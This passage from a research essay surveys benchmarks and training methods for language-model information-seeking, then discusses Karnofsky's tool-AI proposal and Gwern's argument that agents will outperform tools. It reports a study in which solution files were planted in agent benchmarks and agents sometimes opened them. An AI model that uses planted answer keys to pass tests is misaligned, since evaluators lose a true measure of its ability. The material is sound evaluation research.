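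This is good evidence that questions can be graded separately from their use, but the grade depends on what the scorer counts. When the program chose the shots, GPT-4o's questions led to a slightly higher targeting score than GPT-5's, even though each was less informative on average. GPT-4o asked 12 questions per game and GPT-5 asked eight, so GPT-4o collected about 4.2 bits per game and GPT-5 about 3.8. GPT-5 left unused almost half of the questions it could have asked without penalty. Bits per question is a fair measure if each question carries a high penalty, while bits per game is fairer if there is no penalty, so the scorer has to decide how much to penalize a question, as in section two.

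Information gain also measures a question's value to a player who can make full use of the answer. One question chosen for GPT-4o was whether any part of a ship lay in D1, D2, D3, E7 or H1. It scored 0.51 bits, roughly the same as one person's question about whether the orange ship was vertical. A human player could use the answer about the orange ship much more easily, but information gain doesn't take that into account.

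Grand and colleagues repeated the test with the game *Guess Who?*, in which the player asks eight questions and then has one guess at which of 100 characters is correct. Llama 4 Scout guessed correctly in 30% of games on its own and 72% with question selection and a program making the guess. GPT-4o rose from 62% to 90%. Eight questions at GPT-4o's best average of about 0.51 bits would provide about 4 bits, but identifying one character in 100 takes 6.6. A player with so little information couldn't be right 90% of the time, so the formula probably assumed too high an error rate for the answers in this game, and the questions provided more information than their scores indicated.

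### How much of the material an agent finds

Calculating information gain requires a list of possibilities with probabilities, which nobody has for an open-ended request such as "find out about this car". *SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured completeness instead. The agent was given the opening summary of a Wikipedia article and wrote search queries to find the rest. Each query returned every passage of the article that was similar enough to it, and the score was the share of passages found within a fixed number of queries. The agent never had to write a report, so poor writing couldn't lower its score.

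The best result was 42.5% of passages on 120 Wikipedia articles and 29.2% on 80 machine-learning survey papers, which each contain about twice as many passages.

These percentages partly reflect the test's settings. In one example, a query about the acceleration and weight of the Maserati MC12 had a similarity of 0.697 with the relevant passage. The test's threshold was 0.65, so the agent found the passage, but at 0.70 the same query would have found nothing. Wikipedia is also a common source of training text, so a model that remembers the article could write good queries without working out what was missing.

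How much an agent found depended heavily on the record it saw of its earlier work. GPT-oss-20b found 30.2% of the Wikipedia passages when it saw a full log of its queries and results, 42.5% when it saw only the passages it had found, with duplicates removed, and 50.8% when it saw an outline of the article that marked the missing passages. This pattern held for every model, and changing the record shifted scores over a wider range than changing the model did. A completeness score therefore measures a model together with the software that manages its context. It also partly measures skill at using information, because the agent has to understand what it has already found to write the next query.

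Kim and colleagues separately tested whether models can estimate how much they have missed. They gave every model the same partial collections of passages and asked what fraction of the article each collection contained, so differences between models could not come from their searches. The table compares four of the six models on Wikipedia. An R² of 1 means perfect estimates, 0 is no better than always giving the average, and a negative value is worse than that. The margin is the distance either side of an estimate needed to include the true fraction 90% of the time.

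| Model | Passages found | R² of its estimates | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20b | 42.5% | 0.08 | 46 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.0% | −0.53 | 56 points |
| GPT-oss-120b | 38.5% | 0.43 | 38 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 37.9% | −1.55 | 74 points |

Gemini 2.0 Flash often judged a collection nearly complete when it contained very little of the article. With a margin of 74 points, an estimate of 50% from it would be consistent with any true figure from 0% to 100%. Even from GPT-oss-120b, the best estimator, an estimate of 50% would mean only that the true figure was probably between 12% and 88%.

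Finding material and judging what is missing are also different skills. GPT-oss-20b found more than GPT-oss-120b but was much worse at estimating how much it had missed. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the most passages in the survey papers but gave the worst estimates of completeness. An agent needs both skills to decide when to stop searching, so a single score for information-seeking would hide a difference that matters in practice.

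### Clues that agents ignore

An agent may also come across something useful that it wasn't looking for. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, call the ability to recognise and investigate such things *environmental curiosity*. To test it, they put complete solutions into the environments of three existing benchmarks. They added a file named "solution.sh" to the agent's working folder in Terminal-Bench, which consists of command-line tasks, and in SWE-bench Verified, which consists of fixing bugs in real software. In AppWorld, which consists of everyday tasks such as managing email through simulated apps, they added a command documented as returning the complete solution.

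The table gives the share of attempts in which the solution's name or description appeared in the agent's context, then the share in which the agent opened, ran or called it. Command A is a model from Cohere, fine-tuned here on command-line tasks.

| Model | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 81%, 37% | 98%, 17% | 98%, 0.5% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79%, 50% | 53%, 6% | 100%, 0.3% |
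| Command A | 80%, 50% | 94%, 15% | 91%, 6% |

There is little evidence that the agents left solutions alone because they suspected a trap or regarded using them as cheating. Engländer and colleagues had GLM-4.7 read what it and GPT-oss-120b had written after seeing a solution that they left alone, so GLM-4.7 was partly judging its own reasoning. It found no case in which an agent suspected a trap, and few in which an agent said it preferred its own approach (at most 4.9% on any benchmark). On SWE-bench, the agents didn't mention the solution in more than 96% of these cases. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that had learned to avoid answer keys might do so without mentioning it. But GPT-oss-120b was no more likely to open the solution when the file was called "README.md", a name that agents routinely open.

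The agents could use a solution when directed to it. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-oss-120b completed 56% of tasks when the solution file was merely present and 82% when the instructions told it to find the file and run it. Sending the model a message just after the file appeared, asking it to reflect on what it had seen, raised the share of attempts in which it opened the file from 37% to 53%.

These agents would score highly on a test that counted only what entered the context, and almost perfectly on AppWorld. A test that counted only completed tasks would also miss the problem. On SWE-bench, giving GPT-oss-120b a dedicated editing tool raised the share of tasks it completed from 47% to 51%, but lowered the share of attempts in which it opened the solution from 17% to 11%. On Terminal-Bench, however, instructions to explore and to investigate every file raised both the share of attempts in which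 the agent opened the solution, from 23% to 37%, and the share of tasks completed in the unmodified benchmark, from 40% to 44.5%.

When an agent sees a solution but doesn't open it, it is partly failing to seek information, not only failing to use it. The agent has usually seen only a file name or a line of documentation, so opening the file is itself a way of seeking information, and probably the most informative action available. These agents were good at looking for things they expected to need but often didn't change their plan when something better appeared.

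Fine-tuning also affected how often Command A called the solution on AppWorld. It did so in 3.7% of attempts after fine-tuning on AppWorld's own tasks, compared with 6.3% after fine-tuning on a broader set of command-line tasks. The version trained on AppWorld's tasks was still more likely to complete an AppWorld task at the first attempt.

### Choosing experiments

Scientific agents have to decide which experiment to run, then form a theory from the results. *BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains ten simulated environments based on models from fields such as ecology and psychology. In one, the agent picks an age, learns the length of a dugong (a marine mammal) of that age, and tries to work out how dugongs grow.

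The benchmark scores the experiments separately from the theory. The simulation contains the true formula, so a program can calculate how much each experiment should reduce uncertainty about the formula's unknown numbers. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes the benchmark's regret score, which is the expected reduction from the best of 100 random experiments minus the expected reduction from the agent's choice. If the best random experiment would provide 0.8 bits and the agent's choice 0.5 bits, the regret is 0.3 bits.

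Other scores evaluate the agent's theory. One measures how well the agent predicts new results. Another measures how well a "novice", a second language model that hasn't seen the experiments, makes predictions after reading a short explanation the agent wrote. A low novice score could come from uninformative experiments, a wrong theory, an unclear explanation or a weak novice, so by itself it provides little evidence about information-seeking.

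Gandhi and colleagues found that all the agents they tested struggled both to design experiments and to find the right model. Larger language models generally did better. Letting an agent write and fit its own statistical models didn't reliably help.

The score for experiments assumes that the only unknowns are the numbers in the correct formula. A real scientist may not know the formula either, for example whether dugongs keep growing or reach a maximum length. Measuring a very old dugong would help to answer that question, but the score treats the answer as known and gives no credit for finding it, so an agent can lose points for a sensible experiment. This is the problem of choosing the unknown, discussed in section two.

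*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as forces that periodically reverse direction or invisible particles that pull on visible ones. In each round, the agent places particles in the world and observes how they move. At the end, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion. The agent passes if the program's prediction error is below 10% and another language model scores the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

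Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26.4% of worlds on average in a single attempt, and 50% at least once in five attempts. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 21.7% and 36.4%. These scores depend on both how well the agent chooses experiments and how well it analyses the results. To separate the two, Wiemann and colleagues ran a version in which a program chose the particles' starting positions at random and the agent analysed the results as usual. If an agent does better with its own experiments than with random ones, the difference comes from its choices.

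Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did better with their own experiments. The advantage was clearer for Claude, whose explanations kept improving up to the maximum of 16 rounds. GPT-5.5's explanations stopped improving after four rounds, although its predictions kept getting more accurate. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 settles on a law early and then adjusts the numbers in it.

Two of Claude's attempts at the same world show how much the choice of experiment can matter. The force in this world reversed direction over time. In one attempt, Claude noticed that the particles' velocities were oscillating, measured them over longer periods, and found the law. In the other, it guessed early that the force was constant over time, then measured over shorter and shorter periods. These were too short to reveal the reversal, so every later experiment seemed to confirm the guess. This is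 the weakness of the loop described in the first section, where a learner's confident mistake stops it from choosing the data that would correct it.

The open-source models performed about the same whether they or the program chose the experiments. Wiemann and colleagues conclude that these models don't make meaningful use of their chance to experiment. But a model that can't analyse results would do badly even with well-chosen data, so its own experiments might have been better than random ones without improving its scores. Testing this would require giving the results of those experiments to a stronger model to analyse.

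Weaknesses found in one generation of models may also disappear in the next. GPT-5.4 passed 0.9% of worlds in a single attempt, while GPT-5.5 passed 21.7%. Older models' failures in Battleship and on the hidden solutions are therefore poor evidence about the best current agents.

### Exchanging evidence between models

A crossed design would more fully separate gathering evidence from using it. Each model gathers evidence on the same questions with the same budget. Researchers remove the gatherer's comments and conclusions, then have every model answer the questions from each model's evidence, including its own.

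Suppose that two models, A and B, produce the following percentages of correct answers. The numbers are invented.

| | A answers | B answers |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence gathered by A | 80 | 60 |
| Evidence gathered by B | 50 | 30 |

A's evidence is worth 30 points more than B's, whichever model answers. A is also 20 points better at answering, whichever model gathered the evidence. The *interaction* measures how far the value of the evidence depends on who uses it:

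(80 − 50) − (60 − 30) = 0

If the interaction is zero, one gathering score and one answering score per model are enough to predict every cell.

If the last number were 45 instead of 30, A would still score 30 points higher with its own evidence than with B's, but B would score only 15 points higher with A's evidence than with its own. The interaction would be 15 points, and A's advantage at gathering would depend on which agent answers. A may collect evidence that suits its own way of reasoning, or B may be unable to use the best parts of what A found. An interaction can also come from the scale. If A scored nearly 100 with either set of evidence, harder questions might show a difference that this test couldn't.

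Lowell and colleagues, discussed in section three, used the same kind of design for training data. None of the language-model tests in this section uses the full design. Kim and colleagues gave several models the same evidence, which corresponds to one row of the table. Wiemann and colleagues gave one model both its own experiments and random ones, which corresponds to one column.

Grand and colleagues came closest to testing whether information-seeking is separable, because they separately varied how agents chose questions and how they used the answers. In Battleship, the interaction between question selection and shot selection was 0.03 or less for all three models, so the two additions contributed almost independently. But a Captain's shots also reveal squares, which affects its later questions, so changing how it chooses shots also changes the evidence it gathers.

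*Guess Who?* avoids this problem, because the player asks all its questions before it guesses.

| Percentage of correct guesses | Model guesses | Program guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout's own questions | 30 | 55 |
| Llama 4 Scout with question selection | 45 | 72 |
| GPT-4o's own questions | 62 | 67 |
| GPT-4o with question selection | 73 | 90 |

The interaction is about 2 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 points for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figure would mean that the program benefited more from the better questions than GPT-4o did. But with 60 games per cell, chance alone would typically produce an interaction of about 11 points, so 12 points isn't strong evidence of a real one. With 400 games per cell, the typical error would fall to about 4 points.

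An experiment that exchanged evidence between models would need more controls. Each model should also answer with no evidence, since some can answer from memory, and with randomly chosen evidence, to show how much each gatherer's choices helped. Like the passive partner in the yoked studies from section three, a model answering from saved evidence can't ask follow-up questions. If every model did best with its own evidence, researchers could let the answering model run one more search. A large improvement from that search would suggest that the original evidence was mostly sound but left a gap that only the answering model needed to fill.

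## Training language models to seek information

Developers can train agents to gather information better, and their methods are relevant to whether information-seeking can be trained separately from other capabilities.

Developers first have to choose what to train, because gathering information involves several decisions. Huang and colleagues distinguish six capabilities:

- deciding whether a search is worth its cost
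- turning a gap in knowledge into a query
- choosing where to look
- judging whether the evidence is reliable, and whether there is enough of it
- combining evidence and revising earlier beliefs
- choosing what to do after each result, including when to stop

Combining evidence is mostly using information, so even a survey of information-seeking doesn't sharply separate seeking information from using it. Some developers train a separate model for one or two of the capabilities involved, while others train a single model in all of them at once. A program outside the model can also choose the question or experiment.

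### Training only the searcher

In *s3*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search for documents and left the answering to a second model, the generator, whose weights stay fixed. The searcher first uses the original question as a query. It then writes further queries, selects up to three useful documents from each set of results, and decides when to stop. The generator answers from the documents the searcher selected.

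The searcher's reward is

reward = accuracy with the searcher's documents − accuracy with ordinary retrieval

where ordinary retrieval means the top three documents for the original question. Suppose the question is where the director of a certain film was born. Ordinary retrieval returns pages about the film, and the generator gets the answer wrong. If the searcher finds the director's name, looks up her biography and passes it on, the generator gets the answer right and the reward is 1. If ordinary retrieval had been enough, the searcher could have earned at most 0.

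Jiang and colleagues trained the searcher only on questions that the generator got wrong with ordinary retrieval. The second term was therefore always 0, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. This reward, like First-Explore's, resembles the value of information.

The searcher trained on about 2,400 questions, compared with 170,000 for Search-R1, which trains one model to search and answer. However, Jiang and colleagues first ran the generator on about 170,000 questions to find the difficult ones.

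Jiang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-14B as the generator during training, and also used a smaller Qwen model and Claude 3 Haiku in the tests. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of general-knowledge questions. The second row is for a 7-billion-parameter model that they prompted, without further training, to alternate between reasoning and searching.

| Who gathered the documents | Qwen2.5-7B answers | Qwen2.5-14B answers | Claude 3 Haiku answers |
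|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Prompted model | 51.6 | 53.1 | 54.0 |
| Search-R1 (7B) | 54.0 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| s3 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.9 |

The s3 experiment is close to the crossed design from the previous section. The s3 searcher's lead over ordinary retrieval was 7.6, 7.0 and 7.8 points with three generators, including one from a different company, so the interaction between searcher and generator was less than one point. This is some of the clearest evidence that a searcher can learn something that isn't specific to the model it trained with.

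Not all of that lead came from training. The s3 searcher could give the generator about nine documents, compared with three for ordinary retrieval, and the extra documents may have helped. The lead over the prompted model, 4.5 to 4.9 points, is probably a better estimate of the effect of training, although the two also followed different search procedures. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, every generator scored 3.1 to 3.7 points higher with Search-R1's documents than with s3's.

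Jiang and colleagues also tested the s3 searcher on medical questions, although it had trained only on general ones. Claude 3 Haiku answered 76.6% correctly using documents the searcher found in Wikipedia, medical research and textbooks, compared with 74.6% using ordinary retrieval and 71.8% using Search-R1's documents. The s3 searcher's advantage was much smaller than on general questions.

### Training a query refiner

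In *QREF*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a narrower component, a refiner that rewrites each batch of queries from an existing agent before it reaches the search engine. The refiner receives the question, the agent's latest reasoning and the original queries, and is instructed not to add facts from its own memory.

Chen and colleagues first examined 1,992 batches of queries that an agent called WebSailor wrote while working on difficult web-research questions from the BrowseComp benchmark. In 47% of the batches, the queries left out a condition the agent had already identified, were too vague, or repeated one search in different words. WebSailor answered 11 of 41 questions correctly when none of its batches had these faults, but only 16 of 259 when at least one did. Some of that difference may be due to the difficulty of the questions, because harder questions take more searches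 and so give the agent more chances to write a bad query.

For reinforcement learning, each training example came with a list of the people, places or other entities that the agent needed to find at that step. The system ran both the original and the refined queries. It normally counted an entity as found if at least three of a query's top ten results mentioned it. Each entity then contributed to the refiner's score:

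| Found by | Score |
|---|---|
| Refined queries only | +1 |
| Both | +0.1 |
| Original queries only | −0.8 |
| Neither | −0.2 |

The reward is the average score across the names the agent needs. Suppose it needs four. The refined queries find two that the original queries missed (1 each), both sets find the third (0.1), and neither finds the fourth (−0.2). The reward is (1 + 1 + 0.1 − 0.2)/4, or about 0.48.

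This signal depends less on the answering model than s3's does, because it isn't affected by what the agent does with the results. But it still depends on the task, because someone had to decide which entities the question required. DREAM has the same limitation.

The refiner, an 8-billion-parameter model, was trained first to imitate GPT-5.2's rewrites and then on the reward above. The table shows the percentage of BrowseComp questions that WebSailor and a second agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered correctly. Every row except the first also includes a separate filter that removes irrelevant search results.

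| Refiner | WebSailor | Tongyi DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no filter | 10.8 | 39.9 |
| Untrained | 10.4 | 30.7 |
| Trained by imitation | 15.6 | 44.4 |
| Also trained on the reward | 17.6 | 45.6 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 20.1 | 46.3 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained refiner came from imitation. The reward added 2.0 points for WebSailor and 1.2 for Tongyi DeepResearch, and it helped in seven of the eight pairings of agent and benchmark. Information-seeking can therefore improve under its own training signal, but the gain here was modest.

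GPT-5.2 beat the trained refiner in seven of the eight cases without special training as a refiner. It did so partly because it wrote many more queries, but the result also suggests that a stronger general-purpose model may already write good queries. The gains from training a small refiner may therefore not apply to the best current models.

On BrowseComp, the trained refiner raised WebSailor's score by 2.1 points without the filter and by 4.1 points with it. The benefit of better queries therefore depended partly on whether a separate component removed irrelevant results after the search.

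### Rewarding the whole model for correct answers

Search-R1 has no separate searcher, and its model receives a reward only if its answer exactly matches the reference answer. In *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared it with three methods that give credit to individual steps as well as the final answer. They trained all four with the same software on the same 9,000 questions.

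In their version of Search-R1, the model makes several attempts at each question, and training reinforces every step of the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose that a successful attempt contains one useless query and one that found the crucial page. Training makes both kinds of query more likely. The other methods try to distinguish them:

- *GiGPO* compares the steps that different attempts took from similar situations.
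- *Tree-GRPO* branches several attempts from the same point and compares the branches.
- *IGPO* rewards each search for raising the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

IGPO's reward is a kind of information gain, although computing it requires the correct answer. Search-R1, which uses answer-only training, had the highest average accuracy in three of five set-ups, which varied the starting model and the format of its search commands. In one of these three, Search-R1 scored 49.5% and IGPO scored 49.1%. In another, which started from a model with no training in following instructions, Search-R1 scored 45.5% and IGPO scored 29.7%. Zhao and colleagues think this weaker model's probabilities were too unreliable to show whether a search had helped.

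Huang and colleagues also cite studies in which finer rewards made searches more efficient or training more stable. The comparison therefore shows only that a simple reward for correct answers is hard to beat, not that finer rewards are useless.

But a model trained this way doesn't necessarily learn to write better queries. Zhao and colleagues recorded the trained models' searches on 2,000 further questions. At each step, they also had the untrained model write the next query from the same search history. The table shows the average percentage of the necessary documents that each model's queries found.

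| Training method | Trained model's queries | Untrained model's queries |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| GiGPO | 49.6 | 40.0 |
| IGPO | 43.1 | 43.6 |
| Tree-GRPO | 39.8 | 42.6 |

Search-R1's queries found less than the untrained model's, but they also returned fewer documents the model had already seen (4.2% compared with 7.9%). The comparison may slightly favour the untrained model, because its prompt explicitly asked for a search query. GiGPO improved the queries by almost ten points, but its final accuracy on these questions was 63.5%, no better than Search-R1's 64.0%. Final accuracy was therefore a poor indicator of which method had taught the model to write better queries.

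A reward for correct answers can also reinforce guessing. The Wikipedia collection that the model searched lacked documents needed to answer 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions, but Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once. On 866 of them, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so training reinforced the queries that happened to come before a correct answer, even though that answer may have come from memory. Adding the missing documents improved the trained models by 2 to 6 points, more than the choice of training method did.

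Another part of the reward comes from wording. If the reference answer is "Barack Obama", a full sentence naming him as the 44th president fails an exact match. Jiang and colleagues gave the documents Search-R1 had found to an untrained Qwen2.5-7B. Search-R1's own answers matched the reference exactly 43.6% of the time, compared with 17.3% for the untrained model. When graders also accepted correct answers that were worded differently, Search-R1 scored 52.7% and the untrained model 54.0%. So whole-model training taught Search-R1 to phrase answers as the reward required, but it answered no more accurately than an untrained model with the same documents.

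Search-R1 did find better documents than ordinary retrieval in the s3 experiment, and this held with every generator. But its reward can rise through better searching, better use of memory or better phrasing, and we can't tell from the reward alone which one improved.

Training on more varied tasks could make a narrow solution less likely. Paprika (Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on a range of information-gathering games and tests it on games it hasn't seen. But the same model asks the questions and draws the conclusions, so it could improve on new games by reasoning better about the answers, without asking better questions. Giving its questions and the answers to a model without this training would help separate these two skills.

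### Learning when to stop

An agent that writes excellent queries can still stop searching too early or too late. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model specifically to decide when to stop. In their medical experiment, one model asks a simulated patient questions, a second, trained with CaRT, decides when to end the questioning, and a third makes the diagnosis.

CaRT teaches a model when to stop asking questions by training it on pairs of conversations that are identical except for the last question and answer. It uses pairs because a model trained only on conversations that stopped at the right moment may just learn that long conversations should end.

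For example, suppose a patient has reported chest pain. In one version of the conversation, the last question reveals that the pain comes with sudden fear, and the diagnosing model's success rate rises from 20% to 80%. In the other, the last question is about diet, and the success rate stays at 20%. The first conversation is labeled "stop" and the second "continue". Both are the same length, so length can't explain the difference in labels. GPT-4o also writes a reason for each label, and the model trained on these examples learns to give a reason before deciding whether to stop.

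Liu and colleagues compared each model with a rule that always stopped after that model's average number of questions, which controls for the advantage of asking more questions. On 100 new cases, CaRT beat its fixed rule, while the untrained model and one trained on ordinary examples did about as well as theirs. In sample conversations, the model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation got longer, apparently regardless of what the patient had said.

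CaRT also beat the fixed rule, by a smaller margin, on 200 dermatology cases that differed from its training data. The other two models did worse than the fixed rule. This is evidence that skill at deciding when to stop can improve in its own component and carry over to another branch of medicine.

It is less clear whether CaRT's skill at deciding when to stop would carry over to another diagnosing model. The labels came from the success rate of Llama 3.1 8B, which also made the diagnoses in the tests. A better model might need three questions where Llama needs ten, and CaRT would then stop too late. How much information is enough depends on the model using it, so deciding when to stop may be harder to separate from problem-solving than writing a query is.

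Liu and colleagues also applied CaRT to mathematics, training a model to recognize when it has reasoned for long enough to answer. On problems from the 2025 AIME competition, the model was more accurate and used less reasoning than the same model without CaRT training. The model receives no new observations while it reasons, so this experiment tests control over thinking more than information-seeking in the sense used here.

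### Choosing experiments outside the model

Developers can also leave the language model unchanged and have a separate selector choose the experiments. The Model Discovery Agent (Murphy, 2026) and LLM-AutoSciLab (2026) both do this. LLM-AutoSciLab picks experiments for which candidate mechanisms predict different results, which applies the idea behind BALD to scientific explanations.

The dugong problem from the previous section shows why this can help. Suppose that a language model proposes two laws of growth, and both fit the measurements so far. Their predictions are:

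| Age | Growth slows but never stops | Growth stops at a maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.1 m | 2.1 m |
| 15 years | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 40 years | 2.9 m | 2.6 m |

If measurements are accurate to about 0.1 m, measuring another five-year-old dugong can't distinguish the two laws, but measuring a 40-year-old probably can. The selector needs only the laws' predictions and the likely measurement error, and no other information about dugongs, so it could work with any language model that can propose laws in a suitable form.

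Unlike BoxingGym's score for experiments, the selector treats the formula itself as unknown.

But the selector compares only the explanations it is given. If both laws make the same wrong prediction for newborns, measuring a newborn would not help the selector choose between them, so the error goes uncorrected. A language model could fix this by proposing a third law, so the quality of the experiments still depends on the model's ability to propose alternatives. Similarly, in Battleship, an external selector greatly improved weaker models' questions but improved GPT-5's only a little.

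An external selector performs part of information-seeking as a separate component, but the language model learns nothing from it, so it isn't evidence that the skill can be trained separately. To test whether a model can learn the skill, developers could train it to imitate the selector's choices, remove the selector, and examine the experiments the model chooses in a new field.

### Changing the search engine

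A component that improves under its own reward may still have learned only what works for one subject, one solver or one search tool. The s3 experiments changed the subject and the solver, and the QREF experiments changed the agent, but neither changed the *retriever*, the program that matches queries to documents.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Behaviors of Environment-aware Information Retrieval*, studied the effect of the retriever. They trained language models to rewrite questions for four different retrievers, with a higher reward the nearer the right passage came to the top of the results. The models learned a different style for each:

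- *BM25* matches individual words, so a question about which team a basketball player is currently on became a few keywords.
- *Contriever* learned from pairs of passages taken from the same Wikipedia article. For this retriever, a question about who wrote the song "God's Plan" became a paragraph resembling an encyclopaedia entry.

The best version of each rewriter that made one attempt per question raised the average ranking score from 45.0 to 56.9 for BM25 and from 45.5 to 56.3 for Contriever. The gains were smaller for two other retrievers trained on large sets of matched queries and documents.

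These habits carried over to new documents. Without further training, the Contriever rewriter raised the average score on 14 other collections from 28.8 to 35.0. Prompting Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the questions for Contriever lowered the score to 27.4, so in this case the rewriter learned to do something in training that a capable general model didn't already do. The trained rewriters also improved results on financial documents with all four retrievers, though by less than two points each.

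But Yuan and colleagues conclude that a strategy learned for one retriever doesn't transfer well to another. This makes sense because the extra words in an invented encyclopaedia entry help Contriever find similar passages but can make BM25 match the wrong ones.

In the song example, the rewriter also benefited from a remembered fact. Its paragraph named the rapper Drake as the writer, so the query contained the answer before the search began. Remembered facts help when they are right, but a wrong guess could lead the search towards the wrong documents. QREF's ban on adding remembered facts is meant to prevent this.

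There is also evidence that some benefits of training survive a change of search environment. Huang and colleagues trained a system called TRACE on a closed collection of documents, and it then did better on tests that used the open web. However, the training updated the whole model, so this improvement doesn't show whether TRACE got better at searching or at using what it found.

A searcher's skill at choosing what to look for may transfer to a new retriever better than its skill at phrasing queries. To test this, researchers could freeze the s3 searcher, connect it to BM25, and compare it with an untrained searcher using the same tool. They could then repeat the comparison with a fixed program that turns both searchers' queries into keywords. If the trained searcher lost its lead with BM25 alone but regained it with the program, only its phrasing would have been specific to the old retriever.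 If it didn't regain its lead, its choice of what to look for would probably have been specific too.

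## Whether a system can choose its data without having goals

A selector that picks the experiment on which two theories' predictions differ most has no goal beyond telling the theories apart. Some AI safety researchers think a more capable system could also decide what it needs to learn without having goals about the world. Others think that learning well takes the same abilities as acting well, so the best learners will be agents.

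### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a distinction between tools and agents in online discussions that began in 2011. Gwern quotes his account in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* before arguing against it. According to Karnofsky, both kinds of system first use an existing dataset to calculate which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a *tool* reports the calculation, including the likely results and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps, for example, scores several routes and displays the best one. Karnofsky argued that such a program has no reason to trick the driver, because it doesn't try to bring about any result.

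The same division could apply to data. A tool could calculate which experiment would teach it the most, and a scientist could decide whether to run it. The case for choosing data without goals then has three premises:

1. Working out which data would be informative is a separate step from obtaining it.
2. A program that does only the first step need not have goals about the world.
3. Such a program can learn well enough, with people gathering the data, to be worth using instead of an agent.

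The external selectors described in the previous two sections support the first premise. Gwern mainly disputes the third premise. He starts by asking where the dataset comes from, which Karnofsky's description takes as given.

### Why agents might learn better

Gwern's argument has five steps:

1. Some examples teach a learner far more than others.
2. Which examples teach the most depends on what the learner already knows, so its choices have to change as it learns.
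3. Making a series of choices in the light of earlier results is a decision problem, so the methods that train a system to act can also train it to choose data.
4. A system that uses those methods will learn better than one that takes its data as given.
5. Such a system is an agent.

If all five hold, agents will be better than tools at understanding the world as well as at acting in it.

He gives the example of a robot arm that has to grip an object. Gripping takes a long sequence of precise movements, so a dataset of random movements would probably contain no successes to learn from. An arm that can try its best sequence, observe the result and try a better one can make progress. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from human games. It then rose from professional to superhuman strength through self-play, which explored positions that the human games didn't contain.

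Gwern also points out that human records leave out the mistakes experts avoid, so a model trained only on those records may behave bizarrely outside routine situations. The forked tandem experiment in section three supports this, because a good Atari player got worse when it trained on the moves of a frozen copy of itself.

The fourth step is true in many cases but not all. Lowell and colleagues' text classifiers often did no better with data they had chosen than with random data, and the warehouse robot in section five might never learn to use its noticeboard. Gwern concedes that systems that make more choices are harder to build, can need much more computation, and use up some of their data learning how to choose. But he expects them to perform better eventually, by a margin that probably grows with larger datasets and harder problems.

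The fifth step is more doubtful, because Gwern uses "action" very broadly. The word covers moving a robot arm, but also a network's choice of which part of an image to concentrate on, how large to make its training updates and which examples to train on. By that standard, the laboratory that found the alga's salinity limit by halving was using an agent, although the halving procedure is a few lines of arithmetic. Karnofsky was concerned with programs that change the world to raise a score, and choosing examples well doesn't make a program one of those.

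Gwern links the two senses. He argues that no firm boundary separates an algorithm from its environment, and that a system becomes more capable as it gains the ability to model and control more of its surroundings. An image classifier learns better if it can choose examples from its dataset, better still if it can request new kinds of image, and better again if it can search the web for them. Developers therefore have a reason to allow each step. This is a prediction about what developers will do, and it can hold even if a classifier that picks its own examples is not yet dangerous.

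### The proof that an agent can always match a tool

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that an agent can perform at least as well as a tool. An agent can turn itself into a tool by taking no actions except communicating, so it can match the tool when other actions don't help and do better when they do. The reasoning resembles Good's theorem in section two, since an agent with extra options can ignore them.

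This works for an agent that already knows which actions help, but a learning agent has to find out. Gwern therefore also assumes that the agent has enough data to learn to stop acting where actions are useless, and that it looks far enough ahead for the later benefits to outweigh the losses from exploring.

Suppose a tool answers 80% of questions correctly. An agent can answer in the same way or run a test before each answer, and it needs 20 questions to find out whether testing helps. If testing raises its accuracy to 90%, the agent gets 90 of the first 100 right, compared with the tool's 80. But if the tests mislead it and lower its accuracy to 50%, the agent gets 10 of the first 20 right, stops testing, and gets 64 of the next 80 right, for a total of 74. After 1,000 questions, the agent has 794 correct answers and the tool has 800. The agent never makes up the six lost answers, but they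 become a smaller share of the total. The claim "always match or exceed" is therefore true only approximately and in the long run.

The agent must also be able to return to where it started. If a test destroys the only sample, the agent can stop testing but can't recover the evidence that would still be available to a tool.

A more serious limitation is that the proof compares an agent with a tool that gets no human help. Karnofsky's tool recommends actions and people carry them out. If the tool recommends the experiments the agent would have chosen, and a scientist runs them all, both will end up with the same data, and the agent's only remaining advantage will be speed.

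That advantage can be large. Gwern appeals to Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only some of its steps. If human review takes half the total time, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the pace. Waiting an hour for approval makes each round about 3,600 times slower if the experiment is a program that runs in one second, but makes almost no difference if patients have to take a drug for a year. The third premise is therefore much more plausible for slow experiments than for fast ones.

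Finally, the proof concerns performance, not safety. An agent with more actions has more ways to cause harm as well as to learn.

### Prediction from static data, and limited choices

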